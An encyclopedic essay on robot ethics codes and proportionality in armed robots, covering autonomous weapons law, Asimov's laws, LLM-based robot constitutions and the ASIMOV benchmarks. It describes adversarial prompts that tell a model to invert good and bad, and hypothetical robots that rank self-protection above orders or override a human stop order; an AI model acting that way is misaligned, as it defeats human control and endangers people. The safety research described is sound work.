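# Ethical codes for robots and proportionality in their use of force

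## Robots, autonomy and the rules on force

Robot ethics is the branch of the ethics of technology that deals with the moral problems robots raise, from what people may use them for to how they ought to behave. Two of its questions arise together whenever a robot can hurt someone. The first is whether people should hold the robot to an ethical code, a written set of moral rules or principles that might apply to its makers and users or be built into its software. The second is whether a robot that uses force can respect proportionality, the rule that the harm done must not be excessive in relation to the good the force is meant to achieve.

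One hypothetical case raises questions about both ethical codes for robots and proportionality. An armed robot patrolling a town during a war matches a parked truck to the profile of an enemy rocket launcher. The match is correct, so the truck is a lawful target, but a taxi with a driver and three passengers is beside it. The robot's missile will destroy the launcher and will very probably kill some or all of the people in the taxi. A human gunner would have to decide whether destroying the launcher justifies those likely deaths, and might later have to defend the decision. If nobody is watching through the robot's camera, either the people who sent it decided beforehand (by ruling out shots near civilian cars, say), or the robot's software has to decide, or the robot fires without the question being considered. The right decision also depends on details that the case leaves open, such as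 whether the launcher is about to fire and whether the taxi is about to drive off.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically on the world. Robotic vacuum cleaners and factory arms with cameras are robots, but chatbots are not, because they don't act physically. When a robot is remote-controlled, a person watches its sensor feed and makes its choices in real time. If a drone's pilot picks the target and presses the button, for example, a human has decided to use force. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use "autonomy" in the computer scientist's sense, in which a machine is autonomous if it follows a complex algorithm in response to what it senses, without real-time human input. By this definition, a car that drives many routes and responds to traffic is more autonomous than a remote-controlled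 robot, but a robot that can only repeat one programmed route is not. Moral philosophers use the word for a person's capacity to choose her own ends, which is not the sense used here. A robot can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others, as when a drone may steer itself home but must wait for a person before it fires.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and reports that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use it, with slightly different wording. The department's version expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can fire without one. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The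 operator's lack of knowledge matters more. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes, the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when or where, and in the taxi case may never learn that there was a taxi.

By this standard, armies have owned autonomous weapons for decades. Lundgren and Wood list missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's signal) and even landmines. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since the 1970s, selects and fires at incoming missiles using criteria that people have set, and the Israeli Trophy system does much the same for tanks. Israel's Harpy is a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*,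 and it has been sold to buyers in Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. All of these weapons count as robots except the landmine, which computes almost nothing.

The evidence is thinner for drones that hunt people. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that a Kargu 2 drone had hunted down a human target in Libya the year before. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has yet proved this. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states as fact that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets alone. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, is more cautious. Activists say in it that such drones have appeared in select instances, but no widespread rollout has happened. An outsider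 with only the wreckage or a video can rarely tell whether a person approved the strike. So in 2026 the defensive guns, the interceptors, the radar-hunting missiles and the mines clearly meet the definition, some attack drones probably do, and the ordinary armed drone, whose operator chooses the target, does not.

Some governments and scholars have wanted a stricter test for autonomy. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist. They make a related objection to Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 definition, which requires a machine that can change its own internal states and perhaps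 its own rules. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could properly test such a weapon before fielding it, so it would be illegal by definition, leaving nothing to debate. This argument goes a little too far, since rule-changing is optional in Taddeo and Blanchard's wording and almost any computer changes its internal states. The demand for a neutral definition still seems right. The standard view has its own flaws. For example, its wording covers a combat dog, which Lundgren and Wood fix by specifying that the system must be machine-based.

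In September 2026, states agreed on their own wording in an expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that the wording refers to what a system is capable of, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The group had considered tests based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The chair's reading supports Lundgren and Wood's concern that a weapon built only to hit objects will count as lethal because debris from what it shoots down can fall on a town. The chair also made a distinction that is relevant to the taxi. A weapon that goes after a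 particular formation chosen by the attackers seems to fall outside the text, but the text does cover a weapon that searches for any launcher of a certain type and itself selects which one to hit.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

This does not settle whether anything moral happens inside the machine. The philosopher James Moor drew up a scale for that question in the 2000s, and Formosa and Ryan restate the scale with household examples.

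An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose workings can have ethically significant consequences. A kettle that can burn your hand is one, so the word "agent" implies very little here. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves well because its designers made it so, without representing any moral principle. Examples are a cash machine, which acts in line with honesty by paying out the correct sum, and a kettle with a circuit-breaker. An *explicit ethical agent* represents the morally relevant features of a situation and the rules or values that apply, and works out from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good one. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest, because its program treats maximising total happiness as the right thing to do.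 They think engineers could probably build a very crude version today, but treat whether anyone should as a separate question. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. An ordinary adult human is the usual example, and nobody has shown that any machine qualifies.

Formosa and Ryan use the term "artificial moral agent" only for the explicit and full kinds, meaning machines that represent moral considerations and act on them without real-time human input. Such a machine may work only in a very narrow domain. For example, a program that applies the rules of war cannot help a doctor weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care.

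Armed machines fall at different points on the same scale. A landmine is an ethical-impact agent. An interceptor whose designers have blocked it from firing across a civilian air corridor is an implicit agent. The robot in the taxi case would be an explicit agent if its program contained an estimate of the harm to bystanders and a rule about how much harm is too much. Formosa and Ryan concede that the border between implicit and explicit agents is blurry. For example, a robot that never fires within fifty metres of a civilian car follows a moral rule but may not represent one. The border still matters, because a fixed-distance rule is much easier to build and test than a judgement about whether destroying one launcher justifies four deaths.

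### The law of war and the rules for police

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Precautions are the feasible steps they must take to spare civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm they expect is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. In the taxi case, distinction permits a shot at the launcher, precautions might mean waiting for the taxi to leave, and proportionality applies to any remaining civilian harm. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains many of these rules. It also requires states to review the legality of new weapons and forbids weapons whose effects their users cannot limit. Some states have never joined the Protocol, including Turkey, which stated this on the record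 during the 2026 talks.

Autonomy makes these rules harder to apply because circumstances can change between activation and impact. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a military objective while carrying soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to ban those that target people. The restriction would help considerably with distinction, but it would not help in the taxi example, where four people are sitting beside a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

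Human-rights law governs police officers, and also soldiers when they do police work. The ICRC summarises that law as allowing force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, in accordance with proportionality, and with precaution and accountability. On the ordinary reading of the law of war, a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment, and the combatant's death does not enter the proportionality calculation, which weighs harm to civilians. Police must also weigh the suspect's life. If the taxi were on a peacetime street, with an armed robber in place of the launcher, the robot's operators would have to justify killing the robber before considering the harm to the passengers. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people might well spread from armies into law enforcement, where their use would probably be incompatible with these rules.

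### From Asimov to the Geneva talks

The idea of an ethical code for robots appeared in fiction before any robot needed one. Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) introduced three laws that put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. The laws gave him good plots, largely because they kept going wrong. They don't help decide how much force an armed robot may use against people, because they forbid a robot to injure any human being.

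Serious academic work began around 2000. In January 2004 researchers met in Sanremo for the First International Symposium on Roboethics, a term most likely coined by the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among the participants. Some saw robotics as purely technical and disclaimed any ethical responsibility, some cared about near-term matters such as compliance with existing conventions, and some cared about the long term. Roboethics in this sense is mostly about what people do, while machine ethics, which developed in the same years, is about how the machine itself behaves. Early machine ethics programs were modest. MedEthEx, which Michael and Susan Anderson had described by 2007, only gave advice on dilemmas in medical care.

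Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought war into machine ethics. From 2006, with US Army funding, he worked on software to keep a lethal robot within the law of war. This work led to his ethical governor, a component that checks a proposed lethal action and can block or alter it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey published criticism of armed robots in 2007.

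Organised opposition began in about 2012, when Human Rights Watch issued a report against fully autonomous weapons. Under its lead, ten non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a "comprehensive, preemptive prohibition" on developing, producing or using such weapons (Righetti, 2018). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the first mandate on the subject under the weapons convention came in 2013, informal meetings of experts followed in each of the next three years, and states then set up the formal expert group.

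That group's consensus text of September 2026 did not resolve the old disagreement. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a meeting a week later, at which Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, while Austria called the text well below its expectations and asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The review conference itself closed in Geneva on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. States agreed to work on an instrument for two more years. The experts may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties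 can block a decision.

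## What it means to hold a robot to an ethical code

Any treaty that comes out of the Geneva talks will bind governments. Holding the robot itself to a code is a separate idea, and its proponents can mean three things: that the robot's behaviour conforms to the code, that it uses the code to decide what to do, or that it answers for breaking the code. These are easy to confuse because an ordinary adult can do all three.

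### Conforming, using and answering

A robotic lawnmower conforms to the rule "don't cut people" if its blade stops whenever someone lifts it. Nothing in the mower represents the rule, but its designers fitted a tilt switch with the rule in mind. This makes the mower an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. If the switch fails and the blade cuts a child's foot, the parents may sue the manufacturer, but it would be a mistake to blame the mower.

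A guard dog comes closer than the mower to using a rule, because its training affects what it does. A well-trained dog leaves visitors alone until its handler gives a command. But it has learned a habit, which it probably can't extend to a case its trainer never covered, such as a burglar who has fainted. Owners scold dogs to train them, and courts sometimes order a vet to put a dangerous dog down to protect the neighbours, but the owner is the one held responsible for the bite.

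An army can hold a soldier to a code in every sense, but a soldier can meet the code in one sense and not in another. A clerk who spends the war in a warehouse conforms to the ban on attacking civilians without ever thinking about it. A soldier at a checkpoint uses the ban when he tries to work out whether the driver of an approaching car is a fighter, but he may do so conscientiously and still shoot a civilian. A court martial can then ask him why he fired, weigh his reasons and punish him.

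An armed robot conforms to an ethical code as long as its makers restrict it well enough, for example by blocking all fire inside a town. It uses the code if the code, in some form its software can process, helps determine what it does. Engineers can test this by changing only the code and seeing whether the robot's choices change to match. A robot can pass this test without being conscious. A robot that passes may still break the code. For example, it may apply a rule against firing near civilian cars but mistake a taxi for an army vehicle. Engineers can retrain or scrap a robot, and may be able to tell from its logs which rule it applied, but nobody has shown that any robot can understand an accusation or mind a penalty as a soldier can. People have to answer for what the robot does, and which people should do so is disputed.

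### Codes for the people who make and use robots

Several codes address those people directly. In 2011 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, published five *Principles of Robotics* for designers, builders and users. The principles treat robots as tools and products and humans as the responsible agents, so humans must design and operate robots to comply with existing law. They must also make robots safe and secure, must not disguise a robot's machine nature to exploit vulnerable users, and must make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Under the remaining principle, designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security".

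That exception takes the patrol robot in the taxi case out of the rule, because the ministry that commissions it can cite national security. The principles then leave the robot's use of force to existing law. Even without the exception, the rule would probably allow a police robot that carries a stun gun but spends most of its time looking for lost children, since that robot isn't primarily a machine for harming people. The rule also offers no guidance on when the robot may fire.

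Two years earlier the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods had rewritten Asimov's laws, which they thought too centred on the robot. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans who work with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". Their second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so a hospital robot should take instructions from a nurse that it would not take from a visitor. Their third gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand control smoothly to a person and that this doesn't conflict with the other two laws. The code can cover armed robots, since the highest legal standards for a weapon in wartime include proportionality. But it doesn't specify what proportionality requires, so the people who deploy the robot still have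 to work that out and get the machine to comply.

In 2014, Riek and Howard's *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* proposed a code for everyone who researches, designs or markets robots that work among people. Its "prime directive" is respect for human persons, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. As far as feasible, a robot should be at least as respectful as a human would be in its place. The code also has fifteen more specific principles. For example, designers should fit an obvious kill switch where they reasonably can, and should avoid racist and sexist appearances. Engineers must also make it possible to reconstruct how a robot reached its decisions, for use in litigation. After a shooting, investigators could then check whether the software had counted the people in the taxi.

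Riek and Howard chose not to cover ethics programmed into the robots themselves, though they predicted that autonomous weapons and self-driving cars would soon make the topic pressing. They did raise the question, which designers must settle first, of whether a robot should hand a hard moral choice to a person or make it alone. A handover only works if the person is awake and has kept up their skills, so Riek and Howard suggested planned handovers for practice and controls that require occasional human input.

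### Why Asimov's laws cannot govern force

Asimov addressed his laws to the robot. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The robots in his stories have these laws built into their brains, so they use the code rather than merely conform to it.

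Suppose a security robot finds a man stabbing somebody in a car park. It can stop him only by knocking him down, which will probably break his wrist. Most people would accept a broken wrist to save a life, which is a judgement of proportionality. The First Law doesn't allow for that judgement. Knocking the man down injures a human being, and standing by lets a human being come to harm, so the robot breaks the law either way. The ranking of the laws doesn't help, because both requirements come from the First Law. That law also doesn't distinguish a broken wrist from a death, or the attacker from his victim. In war, if the rocket launcher has a crew, the First Law forbids injuring them, so it rules out the shot before the taxi is even considered.

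An obvious repair is to soften the ban on harm. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient injures him. It replaces the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm. This allows the robot to operate, but it also lifts the absolute ban for the robot in the car park.

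With the ban softened, however, the inaction clause, which looked like extra protection for humans, may require a robot to attack. Suppose the launcher is about to fire rockets that will kill thirty people in a crowded market. A robot that must minimise harm and may not stand by has to destroy the launcher and kill the four people in the taxi, even if its mission was only to keep watch. Its commander may order it to hold fire because another unit is about to capture the launcher, but no human can reliably call off the attack. The order falls under the Second Law, and the First Law overrides it whenever the robot predicts, perhaps wrongly, that people will die if it waits.

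Minimising harm also differs from proportionality. Under proportionality, attackers weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which need not consist of lives saved. An attack on an empty launcher that threatens nobody today could be lawful despite some risk to bystanders, but a robot that only minimised harm might not carry it out.

### A constitution for office robots

Engineers long objected that Asimov's laws are written in English, and nobody knew how to program a robot with English sentences. Large language models have mostly removed that obstacle. Engineers can now write a robot constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language, and put it into the prompt of the model that directs the robot.

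Google DeepMind tested an ethical code, called a constitution, on real robots. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe a system that sent one-armed robots around four office buildings for seven months to collect training data, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. A vision model describes what a robot's camera sees, and a language model proposes tasks, such as picking up a sponge. A second prompt then asks a language model to check each task and reject it or pass it on. Both prompts contain the constitution. Its foundational rules adapt Asimov's laws, its safety rules keep the robot away from living things, sharp objects and electrical equipment, and its embodiment rules set physical limits, such as lifting nothing heavier than a book. A final rule has a slot for a human command.

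Ahn and colleagues dropped the inaction clause from Asimov's laws because their robots could do so little. They also put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Both changes suit an office, but on a battlefield, ranking self-protection above obedience would let a robot refuse an order to expose itself to fire to spare a civilian.

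To test whether the constitution made a difference, the team set up five awkward scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and ran the system with and without it. Without the constitution, 9 of the 50 tasks the model proposed were safe and feasible. When the prompt for proposing tasks included it, 35 of 50 were. When the prompt for checking tasks included it too, 30 tasks passed the check, and 25 of those were acceptable. The robots' choices therefore change with the code, as they must if the robots are using it.

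The checking step worked less well in everyday operation. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable. The model rejected 17 of those, along with 28 acceptable tasks, and human operators had to refuse the other 14 unsuitable ones. Ahn and colleagues concluded that a prompt cannot guarantee obedience, and they relied on other protections too. The robots stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor kept them in sight and could stop them with a physical button.

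### The ASIMOV benchmark

People who write rules by hand will miss cases, so Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had models write the rules. They started with an ordinary image of a home or office. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes the change. The model then invents situations for the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and drafts rules that would block the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A merging step then keeps a rule only if it adds something new and does not conflict ethically with the rules already chosen.

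A language model also revises the constitution. It looks for a scenario in which a rule fails, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more. People should then review the text and have the final say. To apply the constitution, the software gives a model the text, followed by a description of the scene and a proposed instruction, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues want this check to run in a separate, guarded "safety brain" that can block commands to the robot's body, but they did not build that system.

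Their ASIMOV benchmark measures how often such answers agree with human judgement. Its questions come from the doctored pictures, from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals, and from moral dilemmas, some of them out of science fiction. One asks whether a school custodian who has just mopped the hallway should leave without putting up a warning sign. The score is the share of instructions that the model classifies as people did, as undesirable or not, and guessing earns about 50%. Each constitution faced an ordinary condition and an adversarial one, in which the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still to obey any constitution strictly. The team compared 339 constitutions, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. A few of the results:

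| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

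In the ordinary condition, the constitution makes little difference. The model scores 83.6% with no rules and 86.3% with only "Do no harm". It presumably absorbed most of these judgements in training, so it conforms without needing the code. The adversarial results are better evidence that the model uses the constitution, because its own sense of good and bad leads it to the wrong answer there and only the text can correct it. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that long, specific constitutions do well in that condition because the model can apply a rule such as staying inside a fence without judging what is good or bad. The test somewhat favours constitutions, since the adversarial prompt includes an order to obey them, while a model without one has to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction is undesirable.

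The rows for Asimov's laws are the most relevant to force. Amending the laws ten times lowered the average from 75.1% to 67.7%, mostly through a fall in the adversarial condition. The amendments add exceptions, such as one that lets the robot perform surgery. The average probably fell because each exception leaves more to the judgement of a model that an attacker may have corrupted. However, in a small test on seven attacks against a self-driving car, five rounds of amendment raised the score of a version of Asimov's laws from 71.4% to 100%. If the drop in the larger test holds up, it is troubling for codes that permit proportionate injury, because they need exceptions of this kind.

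Later tests have moved from judging instructions towards acting on them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and tests of physical limits. A model might be told that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that it may pick up. The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scene more than 90% of the time, yet the models tested on physical limits broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After further training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke the limits less often than any of them. AGENTSAFE, a 2025 test that sorts 8,100 hazardous instructions under Asimov's three laws, shows a similar gap. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), even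 models that perceived the scenes well refused almost none of the instructions.

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test whether the model that reasons for a robot refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. The model released alongside it halts a humanoid robot when somebody is near and resumes only once the area is clear, according to Google's own account, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no questions don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Its alternative has 1,632 tasks, 540 of which play out over a longer sequence. This work is mainly about recognising and avoiding danger. A robot that may use force will also consider actions it has identified as dangerous, and its code has to settle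 whether the danger is justified.

Instead of giving a robot rules in a prompt, *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) puts legal rules into a formal language. A learned model predicts what an action will do, and software checks the prediction against the rules before the robot moves. This makes the rules more exact, but the robot can still break them if the prediction is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model may predict that a cube will land on a permitted square when the push sends it into the forbidden one. A robot that checked whether a blast would reach the taxi would depend on its prediction in the same way.

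### What a code needs before it can guide force

None of these codes would determine whether the patrol robot should fire. To do so, a code would first have to specify whom it protects. Asimov's laws protect every human being equally. A robot that moves from the battlefield to a street patrol needs a different list of protected people, since police must include the suspect. The list also needs definitions. When Sermanet and colleagues tested a generated constitution in a live trial, the model classed an egg as a living thing and objected to cutting it. An armed robot would face worse borderline cases, such as a wounded soldier or a taxi driver delivering ammunition.

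The code must also contain permissions. Asimov's laws consist of bans and duties, and a set of bans cannot authorise a robot to hurt someone. A code for the use of force must specify what harm the robot may do, for what purpose and up to what limit. For example, it might allow the robot to put one bystander at risk to stop a launcher that is about to fire, but allow no risk to bystanders if the launcher is idle. A permission also avoids the problem with the inaction clause, because a robot that may fire is still free to wait.

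A code needs a ranking to settle conflicts between its rules, and Asimov's is too simple for a weapon because it treats all orders alike. An order to fire should never override the limit on civilian harm, but an order to stop should probably override everything else, even when the software predicts that stopping will lead to deaths, since the prediction may be wrong and a person has to be able to end an attack. A strict ranking can't express proportionality, because the higher consideration always wins, however little of it is at stake, while proportionality lets a larger military advantage justify more harm. The code therefore needs some absolute rules and, subject to them, a rule for weighing harm against military advantage.

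Somebody also has to control the text of the code. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda about AI systems in buildings, treats the level at which each rule sits, and how hard each level should be to amend, as design choices. For an armed robot, a sensible arrangement would let the commander on the spot tighten the limit on civilian harm but never loosen it. Loosening it would require approval from lawyers and senior officers, and a check that nobody had tampered with the robot's copy. Sermanet and colleagues suggest regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the constitution with an official version. Automatic amendment would need the most care, because the process that wrote a reasonable exception for surgery could also write one for the taxi. Somebody would have to review any new exception before the robot next went on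 patrol.

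## Arguments for and against building a code into the machine

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether engineers should build a code into a robot, and most of the usual reasons appear in one exchange of papers. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons that machine ethicists had offered and rejected all of them. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, where the eight co-authors answer separately and often contradict one another. Formosa and Ryan then defended artificial moral agents for some uses but not for all.

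The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but they would let academics keep studying them. Everyone who signed the reply thinks the research is worthwhile, but one of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, doubts that anyone should put such robots to work. Neither side objects to implicit ethical agents, such as a lawnmower whose blade stops when someone lifts it. They disagree about explicit agents outside the laboratory. Winfield called the moratorium premature in 2019 because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Google DeepMind has since run office robots with a written constitution in their prompts. That was also research, but it makes the question less hypothetical.

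The case for building a code into a robot rests on five claims:

1. Robots will inevitably face moral choices.
2. A robot with a moral code will do less harm than a robot without one.
3. Engineers cannot predict every situation that a complex robot will meet, so they cannot settle each case in advance.
4. People will trust a robot that has a code, and such a robot can refuse to be misused.
5. A machine may reason about morality better than people do.

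Machine ethicists often argue that robots need morals because robots are coming and can hurt us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suspect that this argument sounds convincing partly because it links these claims, and they assess the strength of each claim separately.

### Moral settings and moral roles

The argument that robots will inevitably need moral reasoning often starts from a very broad idea of a moral choice. Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction, has argued that any everyday decision can become morally charged, since a robot may harm someone by acting or by failing to act. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this is far too broad, because any machine that can harm someone would then need moral reasoning. A factory arm can kill a worker, and an internet-connected fridge can harm its owner if leaking personal data counts as harm.

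One argument against building a code into the machine takes the form of a dilemma. A machine in a moral setting, such as a hospital, either has a moral role there or it doesn't. If it has one, somebody gave it that role and could have declined to. Corti, for example, is software that listens to emergency calls for patterns of speech and breathing linked to heart attacks. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the operator, who makes the decision. If the machine has no moral role, it is like the microwave on the ward, which nobody thinks needs ethics. A therapy dog also works in a moral setting, and its trainers make it gentle and reliable without expecting it to reason about right and wrong.

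The philosopher Fabio Fossa answers in Poulsen and colleagues that if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, handing the whole job to a machine hands over the judgement as well. Corti avoids this only because it does part of the emergency dispatcher's job. A system that took the calls and sent the ambulances by itself would, for example, have to choose between callers when ambulances ran short. Engineers could make it stop whenever a moral question came up, but then it would no longer work alone, as it was built to do. Formosa and Ryan add that a human sometimes cannot step in even if everyone wants one to. When a self-driving car has to brake in an emergency, for instance, there is no time to consult the passenger.

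Fossa's reply doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, because people can still refuse to automate the job. Winfield agrees with the critics on this, and Formosa and Ryan concede that the inevitability of an outcome is no reason to favour it. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that anyone who automates the whole of a morally demanding job also leaves its moral questions to a machine, whether or not the machine's designers thought about them.

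### Whether "safe" is enough

Scheutz also claims that only morally competent robots can keep harm to a minimum. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always managed dangerous machines by other means. Engineers add safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger, and people limit where they use a machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, machine ethicists should call the robot safe rather than moral, because calling it moral may lead its users to believe that it cares about them. In their view, machine ethicists should either explain what "moral" adds to "safe" or drop the word.

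Formosa and Ryan answer the challenge with three kinds of case. A perfectly safe robot may do nothing while somebody drowns. A robot may have to decide whose safety comes first, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were too little medicine. And safety can conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse her pills. Fossa gives a harder example of that conflict, in which a future patient who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating and die. Her care robot goes on feeding her without hurting her, so it remains safe, but many people would say it wrongs her. Michael and Susan Anderson, who built the medical adviser MedEthEx, describe a case in which the right act does some harm. A robot minding a small boy pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car.

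These cases show that "safe" leaves something out, but they don't show that the robot has to represent whatever is missing. The designers of the feeding robot could give it a fixed rule to stop whenever a competent patient refuses food, much as a cash machine is built to pay out the right sum. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas argues that the designers of present-day care robots work out from moral principles what the robot should do in each situation, and the robot only has to recognise which situation it is in. So van Wynsberghe and Robbins are wrong that "safe" is enough, but much of their practical conclusion holds as long as designers can list the situations beforehand.

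A single machine can also combine fixed safety rules with moral choices. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls, because the user values independence. If the user is about to hit something, the chair locks them out and drives itself again. The safety rule always takes priority, as Poulsen thinks it should in any robot that makes moral choices.

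### Situations nobody foresaw

Designers often can't list every situation a robot will face. A care robot that spends years in one house will meet visitors, pets, illnesses and family quarrels that its engineers never considered. A general principle, such as respecting a competent patient's wishes, might guide it where no specific instruction applies.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather restrict the machine's setting than build a code into it. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this does no harm because the program can only play Go. Robbins later called this kind of restriction "envelopment". A dishwasher is enveloped because it washes dishes inside a closed box, where it cannot hit anyone. An enveloped self-driving car would drive only in zones that had signs it could read in any weather and no pedestrians, cyclists or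 human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would still face human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than self-driving cars. Even inside a zone, one car can break down in front of another, or a person can get past the barrier.

People probably cannot fence in every useful robot, but this doesn't establish that a code will help. Winfield thinks all robots behave somewhat unpredictably because their surroundings are unpredictable, so he sees no special case for moral agents. The Andersons are more hopeful, saying that a learned principle can ideally keep a robot ethical even in situations nobody anticipated. That depends on the robot getting the facts right. If a care robot mistakes a diabetic collapse for a nap, it will leave the patient alone as she wished, and she may die. A code helps when the robot has the facts right but no specific instruction to follow.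 This certainly happens, but only in some of the situations nobody anticipated.

### Trust and misuse

Machine ethicists who promote codes because robots are unpredictable also say that codes will make people trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find this inconsistent. They also distinguish trust from reliance, since people feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but only disappointed when a car won't start. If the public is supposed to trust the robot's algorithm, its makers must open the algorithm to inspection. Trust in the designers calls for a code of conduct, and trust in the way they build the robot calls for certification, like the Fairtrade mark on coffee. A company could take all these steps for a robot that has no moral reasoning.

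Formosa and Ryan reply that people can trust a machine because it is predictable or because they understand the principles it acts on. They admit, however, that a code may reduce trust, since a care robot, for example, might have a moral reason to deceive a dementia patient into taking her medicine. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against artificial moral agents. Winfield notes that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the matter. He expects an elderly owner to trust a robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" and then behaves as she expects, and he doubts that its ethics would affect her trust much. The Andersons still think that a stated principle helps, because the robot can cite it to justify what it did.

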